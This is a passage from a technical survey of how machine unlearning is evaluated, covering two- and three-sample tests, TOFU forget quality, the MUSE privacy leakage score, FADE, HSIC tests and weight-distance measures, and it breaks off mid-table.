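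A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. One of the tests in this experiment uses the hockey-stick divergence, which measures by how much two distributions exceed the ratio that ε allows. Let *P* be the distribution of unlearned models, *Q* the distribution of retrained models, and γ = e^ε. Then

HS_γ(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ max(*P*(*x*) − γ · *Q*(*x*), 0)

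where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *x*. (For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.) Each outcome counts only if it is more than γ times as likely under *P* as under *Q*, and then only the excess counts. The name comes from the graph of max(*t* − γ, 0), which stays flat until *t* reaches γ and then rises, like a hockey stick lying on the ground. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for a given forget set exactly when this divergence is at most δ in both directions.

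For example, suppose 20% of unlearned models are very confident about a photo, 40% are moderately confident, and 40% are unsure. Among retrained models, the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. At ε = 0.1, γ is about 1.105. Only the very confident share is more than γ times its retrained counterpart, and the excess is 0.20 − 1.105 × 0.10, or about 0.09. With *P* and *Q* swapped, only the unsure share is over the limit, by 0.50 − 1.105 × 0.40, or about 0.06. The method therefore needs a δ of at least 0.09. At ε = 0.7, γ is about 2 and both divergences are zero.

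The researchers used part of their sample to estimate which outcomes exceed the limit, and the rest to measure the excess. They shuffled the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" many times, recalculating the divergence each time. They rejected the null hypothesis if the divergence with the original labels was larger than about 95% of those with shuffled labels.

At ε = 0, which allows no difference at all, the hockey-stick test and two others rejected all six kinds of model in all ten runs, including both kinds that had actually been retrained. A fourth test, based on a regularised form of the KL divergence, never rejected retraining with larger batches or three of the four unlearning methods (pruning, SSD and random labels). Used alone, it would have suggested that those three methods matched retraining perfectly. The researchers suspect that ten dimensions were too many for this test.

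At ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test rejected the models retrained for half as many passes in all ten runs, and those retrained with larger batches in four. It rejected pruning and SSD only once each and never rejected random labels. It therefore rejected models that had never seen the ten images more often than it rejected three of the four kinds of unlearned model. These rejections are weaker evidence than those at ε = 0, because shuffling guarantees a low false positive rate only when the two distributions are identical, not when they differ slightly but stay within the allowed ratio.

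The rejections at ε = 0 were correct, since training with half as many updates produces different models. But that difference isn't evidence that a trace of the forgotten images remains. Ten images are a tiny part of CIFAR-10, and halving the updates may well change a model's outputs more than removing those images does.

### Closer to retrained or to original models

The researchers solved this with a three-sample test of whether the unlearned models lie closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between points grows. The squared MMD between two groups is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

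With *U* for unlearned, *R* for retrained and *O* for original models, the null hypothesis is

MMD(*U*, *R*) ≤ MMD(*U*, *O*)

The test estimates both squared distances, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by the standard error of the difference. With large samples the result approximately follows a bell curve, so at the 5% level the test rejects when it exceeds about 1.64. A rejection is evidence that the unlearned models are closer to the original models. The table gives the number of rejections in ten runs, with the hockey-stick results for comparison.

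| Models tested | Two-sample, ε = 0 | Two-sample, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SSD | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labels | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, half the passes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained, batches of 256 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Both groups of retrained models passed the three-sample test, which rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD every time. Random labels was the only unlearning method that passed. Ribero (2026), one of the researchers, cautions in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that the simplified methods are not suitable for ranking the real ones.

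A method can pass this test while leaving much of a photo's effect in place. For the earlier photo, retrained models have a mean margin of 2 and original models a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If an unlearning method gives margins with a mean of 3.4 and the same standard deviation, its mean is 1.4 from the retrained mean and 1.6 from the original mean. The method therefore satisfies the null hypothesis, and testing more models will not change that. But 47% of the photo's effect on the margin remains, and someone given one model, equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, could tell which it is about 76% of the time.

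The test also passes methods that overshoot. If unlearning pushes the mean margin down to −1, the models are as far from the retrained ones as the untouched originals are, but they pass because they are even further from the originals. Random labels can have this kind of effect. *Unmerge* used them in a CIFAR-100 experiment to remove 2,500 random images from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Membership inference attacks then classified the forgotten images correctly 87% of the time on average, compared with 68% after retraining. The implementation and dataset were different, so this doesn't show that the random-label models in the CIFAR-10 experiment had the same flaw, but it does show why a pass on relative distance should not be treated as conclusive.

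Like the competition's average score, a combined distance over many photos can also hide a complete failure on one of them.

Rejections can also mislead. Suppose the original and retrained means are only 0.1 apart and the unlearned mean is 0.06 from the retrained one. With enough models, the test will reject even though the remaining difference is negligible. Something like this may explain the results for pruning and SSD, which the hockey-stick test at ε = 0.1 rarely distinguished from retraining.

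Training length can also determine the result. If retraining for twice as many passes made models more confident about everything and raised the mean margin on the photo to 3.6, those models would fail even though they never trained on it. Models that trained on the photo for half as long as the originals might have a mean of 3.3 and pass. The CIFAR-10 experiment couldn't reveal this problem because both of its retrained variants had fewer updates than the reference.

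Two changes would make the test more demanding. The null hypothesis is currently that unlearning worked, so a small sample favours the developer. An auditor could instead start from the hypothesis that it failed and require evidence that it worked. The auditor could also limit how much may remain, for instance by requiring the distance from unlearned to retrained models to be at most a tenth of the distance from original to retrained ones. In the photo example, the unlearned mean would then have to lie between about 1.7 and 2.3.

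### Matching any legitimate procedure

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* also suggests a different null hypothesis, that the unlearned models have the same distribution as models from *some* procedure that trains from scratch on the retain set. This null hypothesis is composite, meaning it covers many distributions. Both retrained variants in the experiment would satisfy it by definition. A method that leaves half of a photo's effect in place should fail the test, unless some legitimate retraining procedure happens to produce the same outputs.

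The researchers say that finding a practical test of this hypothesis is an open problem. Composite tests are easiest when a formula describes every distribution in the family. To check whether data follow a bell curve, for example, a statistician can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the data and compare the data with that one curve. No formula turns a batch size and a number of updates into a distribution of neural networks, so the tester has to train models for each candidate procedure. Five batch sizes, five training lengths and four learning rates make 100 procedures, and training 500 models for each takes 50,000 runs. The tester can reject the hypothesis only if none of the 100 procedures matches, and even then the developer can propose another.

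Evaluators also have to decide which retraining procedures are legitimate. If they allow training for a single step, an unlearning method can pass by destroying the model, so the procedures need to produce useful models. If they allow very long training, some retrained models may be as confident about a photo they never saw as the original models were. An original model could then pass a test on that photo alone without any unlearning. Allowing a wider range of procedures can therefore let more leftover influence go undetected. Testing many images together would help, because longer training should raise confidence on most images, while memorisation mainly raises it on the images the model trained on.

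### Models trained in stages

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on examples of refusing harmful requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* argues that this staging prevents a large class of unlearning methods from matching the result of retraining. The argument covers local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, when they do not know the order of the stages.

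The theorem applies to linear regression with more weights than training examples. Two models start with all weights at zero and train on datasets *A* and *B* in opposite orders. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the weights of the previous stage. The inputs of the *k* forgotten examples form a matrix *X* whose rows are linearly independent, and their labels form a vector *y*. The data come from continuous distributions, which rules out exact coincidences. Both models then unlearn by gradient ascent with step size η.

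The proof first shows that the two orders almost surely leave the models with different weights, and that the difference, Δ₀, lies partly in directions that affect predictions on the forget set. A step of gradient ascent adds (2η/*k*)*X*ᵀ(*X*θ − *y*) to a model's weights θ. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels, so after *t* steps the difference is

Δₜ = (*I* + *M*)ᵗ Δ₀, where *M* = (2η/*k*)*X*ᵀ*X*

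and *I* is the identity matrix. In directions that do not affect predictions on the forget set, *M* is zero and the difference stays the same. In the others, every step enlarges it. Given at least *k* random test examples, the growth also shows up in the models' predictions. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

*C* · (1 + ρ)^(2*t*)

where *C* and ρ are positive numbers that do not depend on *t*. If both models were within a tolerance κ of the same retrained model on this measure, they could be at most 4κ apart from each other. Once the difference exceeds 4κ, at least one of them no longer matches the retrained model.

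Suppose a model has a single weight, the forgotten input is 1 and the step size is 0.05. Each step then multiplies the difference between two models by 1.1, so models that start 0.2 apart are about 2.2 apart after 25 steps and 23 apart after 50.

The theorem's proof uses the order of the training stages only to establish that the models start out different. In the same linear setting, a difference caused by random starting weights would grow in the same way, which fits the earlier evidence that unlearning can amplify differences between seeds. Gradient ascent on squared error also has no natural stopping point. Unless a model fits the forgotten examples exactly, its own error on them grows exponentially too, so after enough steps both models will be far from any fixed reference. The first few steps are the ones that matter in practice, and the bound may not apply that early.

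The theorem also assumes that both models have the same retrained target. If retraining preserves the order of the stages, each model has its own target. The distance between the unlearned models grows exponentially, so it will eventually exceed the fixed distance between their targets, but after a few steps each model could still be close to its own target.

### Four stage orders in language models

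The researchers tested the early steps on five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. This gave 20 fine-tuned models. They then unlearned the refusals from each model with three local methods: gradient ascent and two variants of a gentler method called negative preference optimisation.

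A single target is a fair assumption in this experiment. Without the refusals, all four versions go through the same three stages in the same order, so retraining would be the same procedure for each.

The unlearned models still diverged, including some whose predictions had been almost identical before unlearning. One pass of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average log-probability of refusal phrases by 14.9 if the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had been the last stage. Gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more likely when the largest Qwen model had learned them last. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between stage orders.

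Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of a harmful answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, and then had it unlearn one of the harmful phrasings. In four orders, only that phrasing became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned that phrasing first, the other harmful phrasing also became less likely.

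These results are good evidence that the same local method can produce different models from the same data. They don't show which version came closest to retraining, because the researchers did not compare the unlearned models with retrained ones. Repeating the training of the larger models with several seeds was also too expensive, so the figures for any single order may include chance variation. But recently learned material was slower to unlearn across so many models and methods that chance is unlikely to explain it.

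The researchers argue that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: matching retraining, using only gradients from the forget set, and working without knowledge of the training history. The theorem does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified methods with stronger access to the data or the model. Ribero cites the result as a further reason to replace two-sample tests, but fine-tuning, SSD and random labels all used the retain set in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the theorem doesn't explain why they failed to match retraining.

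### One run or an average over seeds

After settling on a recipe, a tester still has to decide how to choose the seeds. The usual reference is a set of models, each retrained with new seeds, which shows what retraining tends to produce. A fixed-seed reference is made by repeating the original run with the same random choices but without the forget set. It shows only what that particular run would have produced without the forgotten examples.

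The two references can disagree. Suppose one original model has an unusually low margin of 3.4 on the photo because of its seed, and the same run without the photo would have given 0.4. Unlearning lowers the margin to 2, which is the average for retrained models, so the unlearned model looks typical of them. Compared with the same run without the photo, however, more than half of the photo's effect remains. A developer who retrained from scratch with a new seed might also get a margin of 2. None of the photo's effect would remain in that model, although it would be just as far from the fixed-seed reference.

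Removing examples changes the batches even when the seed is reused. To build a fixed-seed reference, the developer therefore has to save the original order of the examples and either leave gaps where the forgotten ones were or fill them by a fixed rule. The developer also needs deterministic hardware routines. Even then, the reference is not unique, because leaving the gaps and filling them give different runs.

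In return, a fixed-seed comparison can need far fewer models. Suppose margins with and without the photo both have a standard deviation of 1 across seeds, and the correlation between runs that share a seed is 0.9. The difference between two runs with the same seed then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.45, compared with about 1.41 for runs with unrelated seeds. Sharing seeds therefore reduces the number of pairs needed to estimate the photo's average effect to a given precision to about a tenth.

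That advantage disappears if the paired runs diverge. Kwok and colleagues found that training is most sensitive to small changes early on, and removing an example from an early batch changes many weights at that stage. The fixed-seed run may then be little more informative than a run with a new seed. Removing an example that first appears late in training should disturb the run less.

Fixing only some of the random choices may also leave a lot of variation. *Unmerge* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and retrained it several times without the tree classes, starting from the same pretrained weights each time but changing the data order. The retrained models' weights differed from each other by about 0.72 times the distance that fine-tuning had moved them. The original model, which had trained on the trees, differed from them by 0.75 times that distance. Changing the data order alone therefore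 changed the weights almost as much as changing both the order and the data might have.

A fixed-seed reference also doesn't suit the usual definition, (ε, δ)-unlearning. If every random choice is fixed, retraining always returns the same model, and the unlearning method must return exactly that model with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A difference in the last decimal place of one weight would count as a failure. Researchers who use this reference therefore need to measure how far the unlearned model is from the retrained one and decide how large a distance to accept. Similarly, Dolgova and Stich used pairs of runs with matching seeds to estimate how much noise their certified method needed.

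A guarantee that averages over seeds has a different weakness because it does not protect against someone who knows the seed. For example, training might store one bit in the model. Without the photo, the seed sets the bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. With the photo, training flips that bit if the person in it is wearing glasses and leaves it alone otherwise. An unlearning method that doesn't change the bit produces the same even split of 0s and 1s across seeds as retraining, so it satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero. But anyone who knows the seed can work out what the bit would have been without the photo, compare it with the bit in the model, and learn whether the person wore glasses. Real networks don't store information this neatly, but developers often publish their seeds or keep them in training logs, where anyone with access to the logs can find them.

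## Testing one language model with one retrained copy or none

Researchers can train hundreds of small image classifiers, but few can afford to retrain a large language model more than once. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) judged that the NeurIPS competition's approach, which used hundreds of retrained models, was infeasible for language models. Most language-model studies therefore compare one unlearned model with one retrained model, and some tests use no retrained model.

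### TOFU's forget quality

The TOFU benchmark contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, with 20 pairs for each. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate the authors and the pairs. Pretrained language models contain no information about these authors, so any information a model later contains about them comes from the benchmark. Maini and colleagues made the original model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on all 200 authors. They made a retrained model by fine-tuning the same pretrained weights on every author except the 2, 10 or 20 in the forget set.

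They score each question with a truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one. For example, one question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers for each question and paraphrased the right one, because a model may favour the exact wording it trained on. The truth ratio is

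*R* = average of *P*(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ *P*(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

*P* is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, and length is the answer's number of tokens. The power 1/length turns *P* into an average probability per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If the right answer gets 0.6 per token and the wrong ones average 0.3, *R* is 0.5. A model that knows nothing about the author should give all the answers similar probabilities, so its *R* should be closer to 1.

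The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios on the forget set. For any value *x*, each model has some share of questions with a truth ratio of at most *x*. The largest difference between the two shares, over all values of *x*, is the gap *D*. With *n* questions, the p-value is approximately

*p* = 2e^(−*nD*²)

Forget quality is this p-value, and a high value counts as good forgetting. *p* falls below 0.05 when the gap exceeds about 0.10 with 400 questions, or about 0.30 with 40.

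None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when the forget set contained two authors. Some methods reached it with larger forget sets, but they left the models unusable. As with U-LiRA, a model that produces gibberish can pass, so Maini and colleagues report general usefulness alongside forget quality. Researchers still compute forget quality against one retrained model, as *TULIP* (2026) does.

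The test also doesn't compare scores question by question. Suppose a retrained model does well on 100 of the 400 questions by chance, while an unlearned model does well on a different 100 because it still contains the answers. If their truth ratios have the same distribution overall, the gap is zero and the unlearned model gets a perfect score.

### Questions are not models

The p-value treats the questions as the sample, but the experiment contains only one unlearned model and one retrained model, however many questions it uses. A low p-value can therefore show that these two models differ, but not that they differ by more than two retrained models with different seeds would.

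Suppose we retrain two models with different seeds, both without data on the forgotten authors. The logarithm of each model's truth ratio follows a bell curve across the questions, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second model's value is 0.2 higher on every question. The true gap *D* is then about 0.08. If the observed gap equals *D*, the p-value is about 0.16 with 400 questions and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with 4,000. With enough questions, the test is certain to reject even though both models were retrained properly.

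Now suppose a retrained model's average has a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds. The difference between two retrained models then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.15, or about 0.21, so a difference of 0.2 is ordinary. We can't estimate this spread from the two models' answers. Asking more questions doesn't help, for the same reason that adding unlearning seeds can't make up for having only one original model.

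Maini and colleagues' own checks show how much the p-value depends on the number of questions. They compared each retrained model with the original model and with the pretrained model, which had not been trained on any of the 200 authors. The gaps in this table are calculated from their p-values.

| Forgotten authors | Questions | Original model: gap | Original model: *p* | Pretrained model: gap | Pretrained model: *p* |
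|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.41 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.33 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.13 | 0.003 |

The original model was closer to the retrained one with 20 forgotten authors than with 2, but its p-value with 20 was over a quadrillion times lower. The pretrained model was not trained on the forgotten authors, yet it fails the test at the usual 5% level on both larger forget sets, probably because the retrained models were trained on other authors' questions in the same style.

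The obvious check is to run the test on pairs of retrained models that differ only in their seeds and count the rejections. Nobody seems to have published this rejection rate. The closest evidence comes from Maini and colleagues, who compared three retrained models with each other on forgotten questions and got p-values of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99. These models had trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, so they differed in more than their seeds, and two of the comparisons used only 40 questions. Even if the three comparisons were independent, finding no rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 63%.

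High p-values are also expected here because the test assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. A question that is easy for one retrained model is probably easy for another, so their results will be closer than those of independent samples. The test may therefore miss real differences when there are few questions and still flag harmless ones when there are many.

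*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) used one training seed and calculated confidence intervals by resampling its evaluation questions. The paper states that it does not present these intervals as variation across seeds.

### MUSE's privacy leakage score

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured removal with membership inference instead. It tested eight methods for unlearning either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books from 7-billion-parameter language models. Its attack, Min-K% Prob, uses the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely tokens in a text. A text from the training data usually contains fewer very unlikely tokens than an unseen one.

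The attack's result is an AUC (area under the curve). With the signs that MUSE uses, this is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen text. The privacy leakage score is

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Researchers usually report it as a percentage. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, the score is −100% when every forgotten text still tests as more familiar to the unlearned model than any unseen text, and +100% when every forgotten text tests as less familiar. Either result reveals which texts the developer tried to remove, so the ideal score is zero. Lee and colleagues found that only one of the eight methods avoided severe leakage.

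The retrained model's AUC can differ from 0.5 if the forgotten and unseen texts differ in some other way, such as subject. Dividing by the retrained model's AUC is meant to correct for this, but one retrained model gives only one estimate of the baseline. If three seeds gave retrained models with AUCs of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.50 would score +4.2%, 0% or −3.8%, depending on which one the evaluator trained. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80% for its own method on the news articles and over 100% for two older methods. Seed variation of this size could explain the −3.80% but not the scores over 100%.

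*EvoMU* (2026) notes that Min-K% Prob can also vary widely between random samples of texts. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which storing a model's weights at lower precision reversed the conclusion drawn from the score. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports both forget quality and privacy leakage, but concludes that current approximate methods should not be credited with privacy guarantees that hold across seeds.

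### FADE: comparing all the answers a model might give

A rising p-value can look like progress even when a model has forgotten nothing. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to unlearn two TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The p-value rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still a clear rejection but looks like a large improvement on a chart of forget quality. In the examples they show, the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they scored it on those answers instead of the paraphrases, the p-value was far lower.

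Their alternative is FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), which doesn't depend on a fixed set of answers. The evaluator samples 100 answers per question from each model and calculates how likely each model was to give them. If *r*(*x*) and *u*(*x*) are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to answer *x*, then

FADE = average of ln(*r*(*x*)/*u*(*x*)) over the retrained model's answers + average of ln(*u*(*x*)/*r*(*x*)) over the unlearned model's answers

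This is the KL divergence used in KLoM, added up in both directions. But KLoM compares margins across many models, while FADE compares the answers two models might give. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. The retrained model gives each half the time, and the unlearned model gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%. FADE is then about 0.88. If a second retrained model gave the same answers 80% and 20% of the time, its FADE against the first would already be 0.42.

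Cho and colleagues recognised this problem and calculated a baseline from models retrained with three seeds. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to that baseline. Gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on retained data moved the model further from the retrained one as unlearning continued.

For one question about an invented author's father, the first retrained model's top answer was that he was a videographer, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.2 (lower means more likely). The same answer scored 2.8 and 6.4 with the other two seeds. The increase from 1.2 to 6.4 makes the answer about 180 times less likely, so the seed can matter a lot for a single answer. But the unlearned models' scores were much higher, from 14.4 to 1,856. Part of the difference between seeds also comes from choosing answers that were likely under the first model.

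They found a similar pattern in image generators that had to forget a painter's style. Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.27 and 1.92 against each other, depending on the painter. The original model scored between 84 and 108 against a retrained one, and every unlearned model scored at least 149. Two of the methods had passed the usual test almost perfectly, because a classifier no longer recognised the style in 98% to 100% of their images. But those images had no distinct style, while retrained models consistently produced images in a wrong style.

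With differences this large, three seeds are enough to conclude that the unlearned models don't match retraining, but they would be too few to judge a method that came close. A high FADE also doesn't prove that a model retains the removed information. An unlearned model that refuses every question about an author will have a high FADE, because a model never trained on that author usually makes up an answer.

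### A guessing game with a retrained control

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turned the comparison into a game. An adversary receives the original model, the training data and the unlearning code, and chooses the forget set. A challenger then produces an unlearned model and a retrained control and presents them in random order, and the adversary has to identify which is which. A method achieves what they call computational unlearning if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than guessing.

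They played the game with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using four unlearning methods and 128 trials per setting. One adversary used membership inference, and the other measured how far each model's predictions on the forget set were from the original model's, since unlearned models tended to stay closer to the original. The adversary was right more than 60% of the time for random forget sets of every size, and every time when the forget set was a whole class.

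Each trial uses a new pair of models, so the sample size is the number of pairs. If the adversary is right in 77 of 128 trials, or about 60%, the 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 68%. This excludes the 50% expected from guessing, and asking each model more questions couldn't narrow the interval much. Each trial requires a newly retrained model, which is why the experiment used small image classifiers.

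The game is stricter than the usual definition of unlearning because the adversary has the original model. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can win when training is random. The adversary runs the method on the original model and checks which of the two models matches the result. This works even if the unlearned model contains no trace of the forget set, so losing the game doesn't prove that the forgotten data still influences the model.

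*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* treats privacy and efficacy as separate problems. One of its attacks tests whether a forgotten example can be distinguished from one the model never saw, and the other tests whether unlearned models can be distinguished from retrained ones. The experiments included image classifiers and GPT-2 small, an early language model. Most of the approximate unlearning methods did not closely match retraining.

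### Testing without a retrained model

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (ICLR 2026) evaluates unlearning without a retrained model. The researchers assume that training on a group of examples leaves a common mark on the weights, which makes the model's outputs on those examples statistically dependent on each other. If unlearning works, this dependence should disappear.

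To test a group of forgotten images, the evaluator splits it into two random halves and records the model's final or second-to-last layer of activity on each image. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) then measures the dependence between the halves:

HSIC = Tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)²

*K* and *L* are tables of how similar the outputs within each half are to one another, and *n* is the number of images in each half. *H* subtracts the averages, and Tr sums the diagonal of the result. The score is high if images that are similar in the first half are paired with images that are similar in the second. The evaluator shuffles the pairing 200 times to get 200 scores, then does the same for a group of known training images and a group of unseen ones. The forgotten images count as removed if their scores are closer to the unseen group's than to the training group's.

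The researchers tested this on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% of the data removed, the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no mistakes, rose from 0.87 for groups of 400 images to 0.99 for groups of 2,000. A smaller network did worse, with an F1 of 0.45 in one setting.

They then tested models that had unlearned 10% of the data, using groups of 1,000 forgotten images. For retrained models, the test classified 87% of the groups as unseen when it used the final layer and 94% when it used the layer before it. For models unlearned by training on random labels, the figures were 84% and 83%, but for models unlearned with another method, Unroll, they were only 3% and 4%. An ordinary membership inference attack gave nearly the same result for all three kinds of model, so the new test can detect failures that this attack misses.

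The shuffling raises a doubt about the explanation, however. Statisticians normally shuffle pairs to see what HSIC looks like when there is *no* dependence. Here the shuffled scores are the measurement itself. Averaged over all possible pairings, the score works out to exactly

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the average similarities between different outputs in the first and second halves. This average depends on how varied the outputs are within each half, not on any link between the halves. A classifier often separates the classes more sharply on images it trained on, so the test may mainly be detecting that. This would still be a sign of training, but a familiar one that membership inference also uses. It would also fit the finding that the test works poorly on models early in training. Its F1 on CIFAR-10 was 0.61 a fifth of the way through training and 0.95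 four-fifths of the way through.

The test also needs hundreds of forgotten examples, so it can't help someone who wants a single photo removed. The evaluator must have some examples known to be in the training data and others known not to be, and the researchers report one case where their randomly chosen groups failed to show the expected difference. The result also depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. Damage to the model can make forgotten images look unseen, and, as in the three-sample test, an unlearning method can pass even if much of the images' influence remains. The researchers tested only image classifiers and an image generator, so it is unclear how well the test would work on language models.

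### When several retrained models are affordable

One unlearned model and one retrained model are enough to establish a very large difference. If the unlearned model reproduces a page it was supposed to forget and the retrained model can't continue that page, the random seed is an unlikely explanation. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Even if unlearning matched retraining perfectly, the unlearned model would score higher than the retrained one half the time, so a higher score alone is hardly evidence that unlearning failed.

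With *m* retrained models, the chance that a perfectly unlearned model gets the highest score is 1/(*m* + 1). An evaluator who chooses the score in advance therefore needs 19 retrained models to get a p-value of 0.05. Averaging over the questions gives a more precise score for each model, but each model still counts as only one observation.

Fewer retrained models are enough if the evaluator assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose four retrained models have average truth ratios of 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.69. A fifth should then fall between about 0.50 and 0.78 with 95% probability. An unlearned model at 0.40 would be clearly unusual. One at 0.75 would pass, but that would be weak evidence of unlearning because the range is so wide.

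Fine-tuning makes repeated retraining practical for small language models. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) report in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU takes about ten minutes. At that speed, retraining 19 models takes just over three hours.

Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models on data that included the facts to be forgotten and 30 on data that didn't, then tested how well common scores separated the two groups. A measure of word overlap with the true answer had an AUC of only 0.79. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used the same design to compare 20 scores. These groups help identify which scores are informative, but they are not a reference distribution for any one training recipe. Dorna and colleagues deliberately varied the data, for example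 by presenting the same facts as biographies or as questions.

Short fine-tuning runs can stand in for full retraining only if the forgotten material entered the model during fine-tuning. TOFU meets this condition because the writers in its dataset are fictional. The runs share one pretrained model, so they show how much results vary across fine-tuning runs, but not how much they would change with a new pretraining run. That is enough for a developer who wants to remove a customer's records from a fine-tuned model, unless the records were also in the pretraining data, in which case they would still influence every "retrained" model.

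## Weight comparisons, permutation symmetry and mode connectivity

Unlearning works by changing a model's weights, so some researchers compare models' weights as well as their answers. The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between two models' weights. We subtract each weight from its counterpart, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, call the distance between the weights of an unlearned model and a retrained one the verification error. They justify this measure by arguing that two networks of the same design with identical weights give identical outputs, and that on any fixed set of inputs the outputs converge as the distance shrinks to zero. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a small average distance limits how much the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights can differ.

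Those conditions are demanding. In the proof, both models start from the same weights and see the remaining examples in the same order. The main experiments also start both models from one saved set of weights. The researchers trained one model with a single batch and the other without it, then tried to undo that batch's effect. Because this is a fixed-seed reference, most of the distance should come from the missing batch. Other studies use the same measure on models that have much less in common.

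Even in *Unrolling SGD*, a smaller distance was not associated with better results on membership inference. Across 27 sets of models with different training settings, the correlation between the distance and an attack's score for the forgotten example was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. If both measured what remained of the example, the correlation should be positive, but this small sample shows no sign of that. Thudi and colleagues also designed a training penalty that brings later unlearning closer to retraining. On a text classifier, it cut the distance from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy at about 92%. However, unlearning had no consistent effect on the attack's score when they trained with the penalty.

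### Swapping two hidden units

Consider a network that takes one number *x* and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies *x* by its input weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by its output weight. The network's output is the sum of the two results. The first unit has input and output weights (1, 2), and the second has (3, −1). For any positive *x*, the output is 2*x* − 3*x* = −*x*.

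Now swap the two units. The network adds the same two numbers in the other order, so the output is still −*x*. But the list of weights has changed from (1, 2, 3, −1) to (3, −1, 1, 2), and the distance between the two lists is

√(2² + 3² + 2² + 3²) = √26 ≈ 5.1

Suppose we instead change the first unit's output weight from 2 to 4. The weights move by only 2, but the output becomes 4*x* − 3*x* = *x*, which has the wrong sign for every positive input. Two networks that compute opposite functions can therefore be much closer in weight space than two that compute the same function.

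The freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of *n* units has *n*! possible orderings, which is 2 for two units and about 3.6 million for ten. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for ResNet-50, a common image network, at about 10^55,109. The random initial weights largely determine which unit does which job, so two training runs with different seeds almost never produce the same ordering.

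In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) report weight distances alongside accuracy, and the two often disagree. They trained classifiers to recognise 105 celebrities and removed one person at a time. Accuracy on new photos of the removed person should be near 0%, as it is after retraining. The table gives averages over five people and ten seeds. The vision transformer is a larger network that starts from pretrained weights, and loss-free SSD is a variant of SSD.

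| Method | ResNet-18: distance to retrained model | ResNet-18: accuracy on removed person | Vision transformer: distance to retrained model | Vision transformer: accuracy on removed person |
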